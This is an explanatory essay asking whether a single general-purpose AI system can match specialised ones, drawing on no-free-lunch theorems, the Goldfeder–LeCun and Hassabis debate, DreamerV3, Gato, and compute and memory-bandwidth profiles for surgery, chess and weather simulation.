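# Can one general-purpose AI system match specialised systems?

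## What would it mean for one AI system to match specialised ones?

A specialist is an AI system whose builders chose its design, training data or final training for one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model is a single trained network that people use for many unrelated kinds of task, such as drafting contracts, finding bugs and explaining blood tests. Researchers disagree about whether a general-purpose model can do each job as well as a system built only for that job.

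In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry. Because resources are finite, they say, a system that concentrates on a narrow task can usually get further at it than one that also has to cover unrelated tasks. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had already argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over whether even human intelligence is general. The opposite expectation appeared earlier in *A Generalist Agent*, where Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) observed that generic models which make better use of computing power have tended to overtake domain-specific ones eventually.

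Surgery, strategy and simulation show how much the jobs can differ. A superhuman surgical system would have to guide instruments through tissue that moves and bleeds, correct itself within a fraction of a second, and leave patients with fewer complications than the best surgeons do. A superhuman strategist would have to choose moves whose value becomes clear only much later, against opponents who adapt and hide what they know, and beat the best human players or planners. A superhuman simulator would have to predict what a storm, an airflow or a folding protein will do next, and do it better than existing programs, since nobody can make those predictions in their head.

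In some strategy games, a system can be better than any human without being as good as the best specialised system. The gap is large in chess. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess, and answer that he clearly is not compared with the best computers.

### How a network learns

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and large models have billions of these. A network's architecture is the fixed plan of its parts and how information flows between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, most leading general-purpose models share one architecture, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism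 helps the network pick out the parts of the input that matter most at each step.

Training sets a network's weights. An algorithm repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights, so the same architecture with random weights can do nothing useful. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on narrower material, such as a large collection of X-ray images. Reinforcement learning replaces examples with trial and reward. The network's attempts are scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, and each use also takes computing power.

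A large language model is a large neural network, now usually a transformer. Developers first train it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in enormous amounts of text. They then use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions and work through problems step by step. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

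### Four things people call "one system"

Sometimes the "one system" is a **learning method**. Reinforcement learning methods have usually needed laborious retuning whenever researchers moved them from, say, video games to robots. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces DreamerV3, a method designed to avoid this retuning. It trains three networks together. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor chooses the action. The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model has predicted, so much of their practice happens outside the actual game.

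One obstacle was that rewards can vary in size from a single point in one task to thousands in another. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with the function symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1 into about 0.7 and 1,000 into about 6.9. With this and similar techniques, the team used the same settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains. DreamerV3 matched or beat most of the methods that other researchers had tuned for each benchmark, although EfficientZero, a more complex method, still had the best score on a test that allows only two hours of Atari play. DreamerV3 was also the first method to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations.

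But the team trained each agent afresh, on its own graphics processor, so separate networks find diamonds and make a simulated robot walk. DreamerV3 is a general method for producing specialists, and Hafner and colleagues leave training a single world model across domains to future work. A successor, *R2-Dreamer* (2026), also produces specialists from one fixed configuration, nearly all of it inherited from DreamerV3.

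People can also mean one **architecture**, reused with different weights. Researchers have trained separate transformers on text, images and speech, and these models share a design but none of their learned knowledge. The architecture and the learning method can vary independently. DreamerV3 keeps the same training recipe but uses a different input network depending on whether the task supplies images or lists of measurements. Developers also train the same transformer architecture by imitation, next-token prediction or reward.

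A much stronger claim is that one **set of weights** can do everything. Reed and colleagues stressed this difference because most earlier reinforcement learning work had reused a design across tasks but retrained the weights for each. Their system, Gato, was the landmark attempt to use the same weights throughout. The team turned every kind of data into tokens by cutting images into small patches, writing button presses as whole numbers and sorting the forces on a robot's joints into 1,024 bins. A single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, small by present standards, then learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action. Given a short demonstration of the task, it could caption a photograph, hold a clumsy conversation, play Atari or stack blocks with a real robot arm.

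Reed and colleagues scored Gato on 604 simulated control tasks, with 0% set at random behaviour and 100% at the performance of the specialist agent for that task. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of them. That was remarkable breadth for 2022, but half of a specialist's score is not a match, and Gato had learned these tasks by copying recordings of the specialists. The most informative comparison is with a model of the same architecture and size that the team trained on Atari games alone. That model beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. Reed and colleagues suspected that a larger Gato would have narrowed the gap.

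Finally, "one system" may just mean one **product**. ChatGPT looks like one system to users, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request. OpenAI planned to merge these into a single model "in the near future", but 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reported separate Instant and Thinking releases later in the GPT-5 series.

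One can consistently accept one of these senses and reject another, as Goldfeder and colleagues do. They sort definitions of general AI by whether the system must be able to do tasks out of the box or only to learn them, and they favour the second kind. They expect a network trained to do everything at once to lose to specialists, unless it develops specialised parts inside itself. They accept joining specialists into a larger whole, provided that engineers design the coordination. LeCun could therefore welcome DreamerV3, doubt Gato and accept a product that contains twenty models.

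### What counts as a specialist

The other side of the comparison needs the same care, because at least three different things go by the name.

The specialised system closest to a general model is a **fine-tuned copy** of one. Gato's training data showed a robot arm stacking red blocks on blue ones, and its team wanted it to stack blue on green. They fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm, totalling less than three hours, and some simulated examples. The copy succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The fine-tuned copy is a specialist by any ordinary standard, but most of its skill comes from general training.

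Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and build a **scaffold**, a program around the model that supplies tools, prompts, memory or a way of searching among its answers. Hafner and colleagues describe one such system, Voyager, which gets about as far in Minecraft as DreamerV3 does. Voyager queries a general language model, but much of its specialisation is in a layer of software that engineers wrote specifically for Minecraft to turn high-level commands into actions.

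Other specialised systems have **their own architecture and data**. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Its designers shaped both the network and its training around that one problem.

What a general model's loss means depends on which of the three kinds of specialised system beat it. If it lost to a fine-tuned copy of itself, the loss may only mean that extra training helps, and the developers could perhaps include that training in the next general model. A loss to something like AlphaFold suggests, but doesn't prove, that the general design lacks something the task needs.

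People also disagree about which systems count as general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to many tasks in molecular biology. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, explain why such disagreements will persist. General intelligence, on their account, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and any way of combining all those goals and environments into one score is arbitrary. A chess program and a self-driving car are both narrow by almost any measure, since neither can do the other's task. For less clear-cut systems, the label depends on which tasks one counts.

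### What counts as a match

The most generous standard is **equal best quality with unlimited time and computing power**. The general model meets it if its best answer is as good as the specialist's, however long it runs and however many chips it uses. This may be the right standard for a single high-stakes decision, such as the plan for a rare operation or a national strategy.

**Equal quality at equal cost** is a harder standard. Two systems can score similarly on a benchmark but differ widely in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that Sol nearly matches Astra on a coding benchmark, though a million output tokens cost $10 from Sol and $40 from Astra. Both are general-purpose models, so this comparison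 doesn't show whether either can match a specialised system. Total cost also depends on how many tokens each model uses. If Sol needed four times as many output tokens as Astra to finish a job, the output would cost the same.

For simulation this standard can be decisive. Suppose a chemist wants predictions for a million candidate molecules. At one cent each the job costs $10,000, and at one dollar each the same answers cost $1 million. The comparison also depends on whether it includes training costs as well as inference costs, which recur with each use. Training needs can differ greatly: DreamerV3 found its diamonds after nine days on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier system that learned from human play had used 720 processors for nine days. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, which can mean thousands of different jobs for a general model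 but only one for a specialist.

The last standard is **equal quality within a time limit**. Latency, the time between an input and the system's response, is a minor annoyance in a chatbot but a hard constraint in an operating theatre, where even a perfect answer is useless if it comes a minute after a vessel tears. Gato's designers worked under such a limit. Their robot arm took 20 actions a second, or one every 50 milliseconds, so they kept the network small enough to keep up. Gato still matched a specialist on the real arm, stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as successfully as a published system built only for stacking. The limit on its size may also be why it fell short on some of those Atari games.

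A model can meet either of the stricter standards without meeting the other. It can be fast because it runs on very expensive hardware, or cheap but take all night to run.

Whether one system can match the specialists depends on what "one system" and "match" mean. One product might, regardless of cost, equal the best specialists in surgery, strategy and simulation, even if no single set of weights can do so in 50 milliseconds.

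## Do mathematical theorems rule out a general system?

Goldfeder and colleagues believe that specialists should win as a matter of principle, whatever any particular comparison shows. Their argument, from February 2026, runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is specialised, so it is not an example of general intelligence.
2. No single algorithm is the best one for every problem.
3. A system with finite resources that covers more tasks has less to spend on each of them.
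4. Therefore a system built for one task will usually beat a system that also has to do unrelated ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues support the first premise by pointing to evolution, which shaped people for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers than walking, a reversal known as Moravec's paradox. They accept that people can learn a remarkable range of skills but deny that this range is general, since no amount of practice lets a person echolocate as well as a bat.

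Even if this is true, it does little to support the conclusion, because it means only that the human brain doesn't prove that a fully general intelligence is possible. But one brain can learn to operate on patients, plan a campaign and fold laundry, and an AI with that breadth would be general enough for most purposes. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes a similarly modest standard, under which general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every cognitive task.

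Goldfeder and colleagues want separate AIs for proteins and laundry because of the other premises. They say researchers should therefore stop aiming for general intelligence and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns something new.

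### The no-free-lunch theorem

The second premise rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. In 1996, David Wolpert proved the best-known one about learning. It concerns a finite set of inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. A learning algorithm sees the answers for some inputs and predicts the rest. Each possible way of assigning answers to all the inputs is a function. If every function counts equally, every learning algorithm gets on average exactly 50% of the unseen answers right.

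The proof is short. For any input that the algorithm hasn't seen, half of the functions that agree with the answers so far give "yes" and half give "no". Whatever the algorithm predicts, it is right for half of them.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) pairs this with a related result that doesn't involve averages. For every learning algorithm, there is some task that it will probably do badly but another algorithm would do perfectly.

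In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, such as testing possible wing designs one at a time to find the best. If every possible way of assigning scores to the designs is equally likely, then any given sequence of test scores, whatever its length, has the same probability under every search algorithm that never tests a design twice. So an algorithm that moves towards higher scores finds good designs no sooner, on average, than one that moves away from them.

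A small example shows how the learning theorem works. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the answer for each is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. An algorithm sees the answers for A and B and has to predict the answer for C. If A and B have the same answer, a "copy" rule predicts that answer for C, and a "flip" rule predicts the opposite. If A and B have different answers, both rules predict yes.

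| A | B | C | Copy rule | Flip rule | Chance if all functions are equally likely | Chance if constant functions are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong | 1/8 | 3/12 |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no | no | no | right | wrong | 1/8 | 3/12 |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes | no | yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| yes | no | no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
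| no | yes | yes | right | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| no | yes | no | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |

When all eight functions are equally likely, each rule is right for four of them. Someone who has seen "yes, yes" knows that only yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no remain and has no reason to prefer either, so a cleverer rule wouldn't help.

Now suppose that simple functions are more common, with the two simplest (yes-yes-yes and no-no-no) each three times as likely as any of the others. The copy rule is then right with probability 8/12, or 67%, and the flip rule with probability 4/12, or 33%. After "yes, yes" the copy rule is right 75% of the time. No other rule does better than the copy rule under these probabilities. If yes-yes-no and no-no-yes were the common functions instead, the flip rule would do better than the copy rule.

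So an algorithm can do better than chance only if its built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, suit the problems it is given. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly draw this lesson too. But it doesn't favour specialised algorithms, which also get 50% when averaged over all possible functions. The theorem doesn't show whether one set of assumptions can suit all the tasks that people actually want done, which is the question that matters.

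The theorem is also about learning algorithms, so it doesn't limit how many skills a finished system can contain. A program could check whether its input is a chess position or a protein sequence and then run the best specialist for it. Such a program is mathematically possible and would match both specialists, though it would take up more storage than either.

The theorem bears more directly on Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal than on the systems they criticise. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is an ability to learn, and no algorithm can learn every possible task well. They avoid this problem by considering only tasks that people can do or that have some use, though they leave "use" undefined. This restriction is sensible, but defenders of a general system can adopt it too.

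### How much structure do real problems share?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are very unlike the average problem in Wolpert's theorem. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces a given piece of data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because any program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list.

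Nearly all possible data are patternless, like the coin flips. At most about one in 500 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible data sets is therefore almost entirely an average over data from which nobody could learn anything.

Goldblum and colleagues turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose that n examples have random labels from C classes. With high probability, every classifier p then has an average loss of at least

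ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + smaller terms),

where ln C is the loss from pure guessing and K(p) is the length of the shortest description of the classifier. A classifier can beat guessing on random labels only by being long enough to memorise some of them. If its size stays fixed while the number of examples grows, its possible advantage shrinks to nothing.

Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data and on labelled photographs, then used the networks to compress the labels. Most of these real label sets became much smaller than random labels could have. The team also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small image-recognition network on the images. The network was designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was false here, but it still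 performed well. The team could explain almost all of this success by the network's tendency towards simple solutions.

Language models are similarly biased toward simplicity. The team used short arithmetic formulas to generate number sequences, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the sequences became more complex. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights were more likely to produce simple repetitive sequences than complicated ones.

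Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose the right method for each problem, so experts don't have to. If the program tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 examples and picked the best, that model's measured error would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The program and its candidates would then together be a single learning method for many problems. The team also combined a small image network, which did well on small data sets, with a large one, which did well on large data sets, and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large data sets.

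All this undermines the no-free-lunch argument against general systems, but it supports only a limited kind of generality. Goldblum and colleagues trained their networks separately on each data set. Their results support using one learning method or one architecture for many problems, but don't show whether one set of weights can hold all the solutions. A network that performs well on airline delays may also still perform worse than the best method for such tables.

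Simplicity is also an imperfect guide to what a network can learn. A transformer does a bounded amount of calculation for each input, and Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents it from carrying out many short, simple algorithms.

Goldfeder and colleagues raise a different mathematical objection to language models. If a model has a probability e of making an error at each token, an answer of n tokens has a probability (1 − e)ⁿ of containing no errors. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and it matters only if the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. The objection applies equally to a specialised system that writes one token at a time, so it is an argument against producing answers that way, not against generality.

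### General or universal?

Some definitions of intelligence really do cover every problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known one in 2007, under the name "universal intelligence". They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could in principle produce. An agent π has the score

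Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments μ, V is the reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit program about one in a million.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible, because no finite system could be strong in so many environments. That seems right if "strong" means close to the best possible in all of them, but it doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorem. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, much as the example above gave more weight to constant functions, so some agents do score higher than others. A separate weakness of their measure is that an environment's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and a contrived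 choice of language can put almost any agent at the top.

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed over whether generality has to mean anything this ambitious. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as one example, saying that people play it badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore many lines of play.

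Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The standard for this is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Hassabis believes that human brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximate Turing machines. On chess, he found it more telling that people had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

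Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, deny that they confused the two ideas and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people don't notice the rest because they can't see their own blind spots.

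They are right that time and memory can't be left out. Suppose a chess engine examines ten million positions in one second. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow the same program and reach the same move, but at one position a minute this would take 19 years. The two are equivalent in Hassabis's sense, but the person would be far too slow to match the engine in an actual game. Present models may also lack the full generality of a Turing machine. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer's limited context keeps it from being one, even when it reasons step by step.

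Yet the reply about blind spots has the same flaw as the no-free-lunch argument. The vast majority of possible problems have no pattern, and specialists can't solve those either. People can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, but that doesn't show whether one system can handle the few thousand jobs that someone would pay for. Hassabis describes what a kind of system could eventually learn, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what a finite system can't cover. Both could be right whether or not one system can match the specialists.

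### Finite resources

The stronger part of the case against general systems is about limited energy. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. An equal share does shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but nobody needs a system for infinitely many tasks. The argument also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common.

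Suppose instead that ten tasks each require 100 units of learning, of which 90 are the same for all ten. The shared part might include reading, arithmetic and how solid objects move. Ten specialists that each learn from scratch need 1,000 units in total. One general system needs 90 units for the shared part and 10 more for each task, for a total of 190. If the tasks shared nothing, the general system would also need 1,000 units.

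The general system still loses if its budget is only as large as one specialist's. With 100 units, it can learn the shared part and then has one unit left for each task, while a specialist has ten. So the result depends on whether the general system is compared with one specialist or with all the specialists it would replace. Developers can make either side look better by choosing the comparison that favours it.

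The best possible specialist network is always at least as good at its task as the best possible general network of the same size. If the general network were the best one of that size for protein folding, for example, developers could use it as the specialist. The two can tie when the general network has enough room for everything the task requires. Developers may also fail to find the best specialist, especially if they have little data for its task.

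Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They expect future builders of protein-folding systems to need to know less about proteins, but they claim that such a system would still gain from working on proteins alone.

They support this with analogies from biology, where a species that copes with many habitats rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. They also note that planning problems can be intractable in the worst cases, and that an agent which faces fewer kinds of problem can exploit their structure to avoid those cases. The planning point seems to me a weak case for separate systems, because a general agent could use the same shortcuts once it had recognised the kind of problem.

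Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made an older version of the argument from limited resources in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly treats intelligence as many separate abilities rather than one quantity. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, but this doesn't rank squirrels above or below people on a single scale. Kelly then uses an engineering rule, "You cannot optimize every dimension," to argue that a mind that did everything would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many things and excellent at none. Kelly also anticipated the reply to Hassabis by arguing that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory.

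Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale, and expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. But an uneven system can be better than every specialist at the things it does well. Kelly's rule about trade-offs is a stronger objection to general systems, though it applies only to designs that are already as good as their resources allow. Below that limit, a better design can improve several abilities at once. The rule also doesn't establish how much ability would be lost, and a loss too small to measure would hardly matter.

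### When a generalist loses nothing

A theorem from 2026 gives conditions under which there is no sacrifice at all. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a language model as something that sorts possible states of the world into groups. If the model makes the same predictions for two states, it has merged them. The lowest loss it can achieve has two parts:

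loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess loss.

The unavoidable part would remain even if the model were given the exact state of the world. The excess comes from merging states that require different predictions, and it is zero if the model has merged only states whose differences don't matter for its tasks.

Dalla Riva proves that if a model has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of several tasks, it also has zero excess loss on each task, so it matches every specialist. This is because the excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the tasks. None of these can be negative, so their average is zero only if all of them are zero. A specialist that has merged states whose differences matter for another task will do worse than the generalist on that task.

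A clinic's patients might have an infection, a penicillin allergy, both or neither. One specialist model predicts infections and another predicts allergies, so each needs to distinguish only two groups of patients. A general model has to distinguish all four. If it can, it matches both specialists. If it can distinguish only two, it will do worse than a specialist on at least one task, however it divides the patients.

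The theorem therefore depends on capacity, and Dalla Riva shows that a model too small to make all the necessary distinctions must have some excess loss. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the distinctions it has, but doesn't show that training will ever produce such a model. Dalla Riva's experiments, on tiny transformers trained on translated books and computer code, tested other parts of the theory.

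Real models will have some excess loss, which quickly weakens the guarantee. If the average excess over 100 tasks is 0.01, all of it could fall on one task, where the excess would be 1. A model could therefore have a near-perfect average and still be far behind the specialist on one task, such as protein folding.

Another of Dalla Riva's results suggests where such gaps are likely to appear. If each distinction carries a penalty, a model should keep only those that improve its predictions by more than the penalty. For example, if a distinction between two kinds of protein carries a penalty of 0.01 and improves a protein specialist's predictions by 0.05, the specialist should keep it. A general model that spends a hundredth of its training on proteins and has no other use for the distinction should drop it, because the average improvement is only 0.0005. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary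 training follows this rule exactly. If it follows the rule even roughly, general models should first lose fine details that matter in only one field, and a larger network should lose fewer of them if its penalty for storing each one is smaller.

### Specialised parts inside one system

Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", and this concession changes what their argument can establish. Such a system might send different tasks to different parts of itself. Some large networks, known as mixtures of experts, already send each input through only some of their parts. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention negative transfer, in which learning one task harms performance on another, as a reason a network might need such divisions.

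But a network with specialised parts can still be one set of weights, trained together and delivered as one model, so a buyer choosing between one system and twenty would count it as one. The concession therefore removes the claim that predicting protein structures and folding laundry require separate AI systems. The remaining claim is that good performance at unrelated tasks requires some division of labour, either between systems or within one.

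That claim is plausible, but scores alone can't test it because it fits either result. Goldfeder and colleagues could say they had predicted it if a general model fell short of a specialised protein model, or that the general model must have specialised internally if it did just as well. To find out whether they were right, researchers would have to look inside the network and check whether different parts of it do the different jobs.

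## Do surgery, strategy and simulation need different memory and computing power?

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from finite resources is mainly about learning, but a separate argument is about running a system once it has learned. Even if one network could learn to operate on patients, plan a campaign and forecast the weather, these jobs might make such different demands on a computer that a design suited to one would suit the others badly.

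Tasks differ in the response time, memory, calculation and data flow they need, and the argument for specialised systems is strongest where these needs conflict. A surgical robot that has to react within milliseconds needs a nearby chip and a network small enough to finish in time. A strategic planner with an hour to decide benefits from a bigger network, a longer search and a large store of earlier results. A weather simulator has to update hundreds of millions of numbers together. On this argument, a single system for all three would be too slow for surgery or too small for strategy, and it would have the wrong kind of input for simulation.

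### Three resource profiles

A surgical robot runs a control loop, repeatedly reading its sensors, calculating a command and moving. The innermost loop, which holds each motor at its intended position, typically repeats about a thousand times a second, so each calculation has about a millisecond. Decisions about where an instrument should go next can take longer. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) describes a system that follows an instruction in words to steer an endoscope towards a target outside the camera's view. Its network takes an average of 70.1 milliseconds per run on a high-end desktop graphics processor. OpenVLA, a general robot model tested on the same machine, took about 190 milliseconds.

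Distance adds to the delay. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, calculated the best possible speeds for π0, a robot-control model with 2.7 billion parameters. If a fast cable connects the robot to a data-centre chip, a command can follow the camera image after 3.3 milliseconds. If the same chip is in a distant data centre and the robot connects over a 4G phone network, the delay is 273 milliseconds, nearly all of it from the network. A surgical robot's computer therefore has to be near the patient, but it doesn't have to be small, because the robot stays in one room and the hospital could put a powerful server next door.

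Chess gives the clearest figures for strategy. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that their program AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while the conventional chess program Stockfish examined 70 million. Each had a minute per move, enough for AlphaZero to examine about 4.8 million positions and Stockfish about 4.2 billion.

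Stockfish also keeps a large table of positions it has already examined. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and looking up the earlier result is quicker than repeating the analysis. The table took up one gigabyte in the match against AlphaZero. SPEC's processor benchmark *706.stockfish_r* uses tables of 1.6 gigabytes, and a related test uses 48 gigabytes. This kind of search needs billions of calculations and scattered lookups, none of them demanding on its own.

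A weather simulator, for example, has to update its whole state at once. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) covers the globe with a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Each point has 227 values: five for conditions at the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. A single state therefore contains 235,680,480 numbers. GraphCast takes in two states, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then uses its prediction as the latest state and repeats, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 rounds.

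GraphCast's network has only 36.7 million parameters, and its input contains almost 13 times as many numbers. Large language models have the opposite proportions, using billions of parameters to process each word. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two large language models from China that can take into account a million tokens of text at once, a limit called the context window. At one token per number, a single state of the weather would fill that window 236 times.

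### The method matters as much as the task

These figures make the jobs look more incompatible than they are, because they describe particular programs. AlphaZero and Stockfish both played chess but used computing power very differently. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on 64 threads of ordinary processors and examined 875 times as many positions. AlphaZero still won their match without losing a game, because it used a neural network to concentrate on the most promising moves, whereas Stockfish judged positions by handwritten rules.

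Stockfish's developers later replaced those rules with a small neural network, designed so that a move requires recalculating only part of its first layer. The network still slows Stockfish down. In a test in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second, while Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, examined about 4.6 million.

The organisers of computer chess championships have to compare these profiles. In the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Rebel (2026) asked whether it was fair to give Stockfish up to 512 processor threads and its rival Leela, which works much like AlphaZero, eight graphics processors. Another participant replied that the graphics processors used 4,600 watts and the ordinary processors 720. He said the two kinds of hardware weren't directly comparable, but he could think of no measure by which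 the conditions favoured Stockfish.

Weather forecasting methods also differ in how much computing power they need. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip from the same family that AlphaZero used. The leading European forecast in 2022 took about an hour of solving physical equations on a supercomputer, though it used a finer grid.

The comparison with the context window also overstates the problem, because it assumes one token per number, which is a very wasteful format. Inside a transformer, each token becomes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, so an input network could learn to pack all 227 values at a grid point into one token. The whole state would then need 1,038,240 tokens.

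GraphCast compresses the state further. Its first layer gathers the grid into 40,962 points on a coarser mesh, the middle layers pass information around the mesh, and the last layer spreads the result back over the grid. With one token per mesh point, the state would fill about 4% of a million-token window. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so 25 times fewer tokens would mean about 640 times fewer comparisons. A language model with such an input network might still forecast badly, but not because of the size of the state.

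### How memory limits speed

The most serious form of the resource argument concerns memory bandwidth, the amount of data that a chip can move each second between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. The weights of a large model are too big to stay inside those circuits. For every step, the chip has to fetch all the active parameters, which are the weights that the model uses for that step. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, this fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. So

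time per step ≥ active parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth.

If a model has 55 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 55 gigabytes per step. At 8 terabytes a second, this takes 6.9 milliseconds, which allows about 145 steps a second. If the model controls a robot arm and has to write seven numbers for each action, six for movement and one for the gripper, each action takes seven steps, or 48 milliseconds. The arm therefore gets at most 21 actions a second. A model with 3 billion active parameters could manage 381 actions a second on the same chip.

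The B100, the fastest chip that Jiang and colleagues considered, has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. NVIDIA lists 19.2 terabytes a second for its newer Rubin chip, which is now in full production. In October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had lowered its bandwidth targets for that generation. Chips that fit inside a robot are far slower. Jetson Thor, one of the best, reads 0.27 terabytes a second.

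| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 55 billion: steps per second | 55 billion: actions per second | 3 billion: steps per second | 3 billion: actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | 0.27 | 5 | 0.7 | 90 | 13 |
| B100 | 8 | 145 | 21 | 2,667 | 381 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 349 | 50 | 6,400 | 914 |

On the robot's own chip, the large model would take 1.4 seconds per action. Simulation would be even slower. The model would need almost 19 days to predict the next six hours of weather if it had to generate the forecast one number at a time at 145 steps a second.

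This limit applies to one way of running a model, and it leaves out several things that would make the model slower. The chip also has to do the arithmetic, which takes most of the time when a model processes camera images, and read the model's notes on earlier inputs. If π0 kept notes on 1,000 past moments, they would take up 13 gigabytes, and Jiang and colleagues calculate that its speed on a B100 would fall from 314 runs a second to 12. Cameras and motors add delays, and so does software. The carefully tuned version of π0 in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) reached 73% to 83% of the speed that Jiang and colleagues' method predicts.

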